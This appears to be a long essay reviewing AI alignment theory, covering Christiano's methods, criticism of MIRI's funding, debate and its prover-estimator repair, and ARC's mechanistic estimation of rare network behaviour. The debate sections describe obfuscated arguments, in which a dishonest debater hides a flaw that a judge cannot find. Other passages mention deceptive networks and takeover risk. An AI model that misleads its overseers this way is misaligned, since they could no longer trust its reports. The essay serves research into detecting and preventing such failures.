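How worrying an impossibility proof would be depends on its assumptions. If it relied on the toy model's lack of a current network, it would have little bearing on real training. A proof that nobody can write a safe objective even for choosing the best of a few options would be much more worrying, since one step of local search closely resembles such a choice. A failure in the simple model of local search that Christiano wanted to see next would be more informative, because that model is closer to real training.

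### Objections to the method

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 with help from outside researchers. It had strong reservations about how much progress MIRI had made and how relevant the work was to real AI risks, but still gave MIRI $500,000. Around the same time, it gave about ten times as much to a research centre led by Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. In 2017, Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey said that MIRI's approach had won little support among AI researchers.

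That lack of support was weak evidence, because most AI researchers at the time did not take the risks of very capable AI seriously. The complaint about progress is harder to answer, since outsiders can't easily distinguish a theory that needs more time from one that will never produce anything. Open Philanthropy itself raised its funding to $3.75 million in 2017, partly because an outside reviewer thought highly of MIRI's new work on assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements.

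Other critics believe that experiments on real AI models teach us more. Anthropic reported in 2026 that automated researchers had developed methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure. The best of these methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used to develop them. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well. If AI systems can run such experiments quickly, that weakens Christiano's argument that thinking is faster. However, Anthropic's conclusion covers only "well-characterized failures", and many of Christiano's stories concern failures that nobody has yet seen.

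Christiano wanted theory to accompany experiments, not replace them. In *My research methodology*, he estimated a perhaps 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, and recommended doing both kinds of work at once. Even a method that looked good on paper would need measurements. For example, a proof might show that aligning a system multiplies its cost by some fixed factor, but it would matter a great deal whether that factor was 1.01 or 101. He expected the practical work to eventually exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

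Toy cases may also leave out what matters. Christiano's examples are networks that simulate physics or make deductions from axioms. He agrees that no real network would learn to do only that, but he expects powerful networks to do similar things as part of a much messier whole. He also knows of no alignment method that works because a network is complicated. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts. This is a good reason to take toy failures seriously when a method must account for everything a network does, but a weaker one when the method needs only one understandable part, such as a reliable internal sign that the network is lying.

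Some researchers doubt that intelligence has a simple theory. If they are right, any model simple enough to analyse will rest on unrealistic assumptions. Others reply that the motion of the planets also looked hopelessly complicated before Newton. We can't settle this in advance, but theory doesn't have to come first. Engineers built commercial steam engines more than a century before there was a science of thermodynamics, although James Watt's improved engine probably owed something to Joseph Black's research on heat.

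Christiano's "plausible story" also has no precise definition. A computer scientist can support a claim that an algorithm is slow by writing down the exact input that slows it down, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Christiano compares his method to early cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. He admits that most of computer science leaves this stage quickly. When Rohin Shah asked how he decides that a failure story is good enough to abandon a proposal, Christiano said that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. This low bar makes the method good at rejecting proposals, but a rejection gives little information about how likely the failure is.

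### What became of Opt

Nobody seems to have published a safe design based on Opt or a proof that there isn't one. Christiano told Wei Dai in 2019 that he would work on the problem "at least a little" and was encouraging others to think about it. His standard for success was finding a strategy or a clear argument that none exists, and the project has not met it.

The post did have some smaller uses. Shah liked it mainly because comparing Opt with ordinary training helped him see why iterated amplification is designed as it is. Two years later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* took up the part of the problem about getting honest answers from a predictor. That difficulty arises in both program search and gradient-based training, so it was probably a better toy problem than Opt as a whole.

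In early 2024, MIRI announced that it would shift its priority from research to policy and public communication, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

### A flaw in debate and a partial repair

Theory has a better record in work on debate. The original 2018 proposal included a theorem that two perfect debaters and a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous amount of time. The theorem assumes perfect play, but real debaters may be unable to find the best reply.

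Experiments with human debaters exposed this weakness. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. If one of the argument's 100 steps is wrong and an honest opponent has time to check only one, she has a 1 per cent chance of finding the mistake, so she may lose even if she knows that the conclusion is false.

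The prover-estimator protocol of June 2025 deals with this by letting the opponent answer with probabilities. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. If the estimator gives each of the 100 steps a probability of 99 per cent and the steps are independent, the chance that they are all correct is only 37 per cent. The estimator can therefore give the conclusion a low probability without finding the mistake. The prover can challenge a probability only by arguing that it is too high or too low.

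The accompanying proof shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't reverse the conclusion. The new theorem replaces the assumption of perfect play with a weaker one. How many of the arguments that people care about are stable is still an empirical question. Researchers found the flaw through experiments and partly repaired it through theory, which is roughly the division of labour that Christiano had recommended.

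### Theory and the work it was used to justify

Ngo makes a different complaint about this period, that whatever the theoretical merits of amplification and debate, their inventors' engineering work was separate from those theories from the start. Much of that work was on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In one well-known result, OpenAI's raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion weights and this training to one with 175 billion weights and no such training. The same techniques went into ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into the field.

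If Ngo is right, ideas meant to make AI safer gave prestige to work that mainly made it more capable. Christiano disputes part of this and argues that human feedback mattered little to ChatGPT's success, though Ngo finds his reasons unconvincing. It is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Either way, Ngo's criticism is about how researchers used a theory and doesn't affect whether its theorems are correct.

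Ngo also objects to the theory itself. He broadly agrees with Yudkowsky that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between its many copies of a model. But he doesn't conclude that researchers should do less theory, and he is enthusiastic about the kind of foundational research that MIRI did. He faults Christiano for treating work on today's methods and work on understanding intelligence as alternatives, since a better understanding of intelligence might help people align the neural networks they already have.

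Christiano has since moved some way towards this position. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should now make up the large majority of alignment work. He is prouder of his 2016 prediction that developers might build very capable AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and Ngo agrees that this prediction has held up.

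### From honest reporters to tiny networks

Since *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to much smaller problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of ARC's researchers, describes its long-term plan, which is to estimate from a network's weights how often it would do something catastrophic, and then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

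Testing alone can't estimate how often very rare behaviour occurs. Suppose a unit in a network triggers bad behaviour only when thirty independent input bits are all 1, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the bad behaviour. Someone who reads the weights can raise one half to the thirtieth power and find that it happens about once in a billion inputs. ARC calls this a *mechanistic estimate*. ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, because a deceptive network would make that assumption false.

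ARC's current work rests on a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, that every kind of network has a mechanistic method at least as accurate as random testing for the same amount of computation. In its simplest form, the conjecture concerns the average over networks with random weights. ARC already has a method that beats random testing on one simple kind of network. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn. According to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, ARC has offered over $150,000 in prizes for methods that predict the average of each of a network's 256 outputs within a fixed computing budget.

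Random networks are the easy case because their weights have not been trained to do anything. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) studies small trained networks. The most closely studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Weights | Length of the list | Accuracy | Accuracy of a handmade network | Researchers' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
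| **10** | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| **32** | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| **432** | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partial |

The smallest network essentially subtracts one number from the other, but in some cases it weights the two numbers differently by about one part in 2,000. From this difference, the researchers calculated that it should make one mistake in about 13,000 lists, which is very close to the rate they measured. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of lists to give an equally good answer. They also set all ten weights to exactly 1 or −1, which produced a version that makes no mistakes.

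This approach fails for a network with 432 weights. The researchers worked out roughly what five of the sixteen hidden units do. One, for instance, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. But most of the other eleven have many connections, and the small errors in each description add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to predict this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it.

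The success with random weights has not yet carried over to even a very small trained network. ARC's researchers point out that language models can easily do the same tasks, so fully understanding a language model would practically require fully understanding networks like these. The failure is a clear reason for caution for anyone who hopes to understand a large model completely, but less so for researchers who want only to detect particular kinds of misbehaviour.

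The ARC overview acknowledges that several other parts of the plan are missing. To extend the estimates to trained networks, ARC needs to describe the structure that training adds, but it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. Obfuscation could make a finished network impossible to analyse, so ARC intends to follow a network throughout training and record structure as it forms. ARC has spent little time on real-world data, and even less on what a system should be aligned to. It also hoped to detect when a network gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has been able to state this as a precise conjecture.

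Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and presents its research as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of that at 20 to 30 per cent. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation of the kind that mathematicians and physicists eventually find for surprising results. He gives less than even odds that finding this explanation is not much harder than training the network.

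Christiano puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. But ARC's bets are more specific than the search for a safe design based on Opt, and he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months if they fail.
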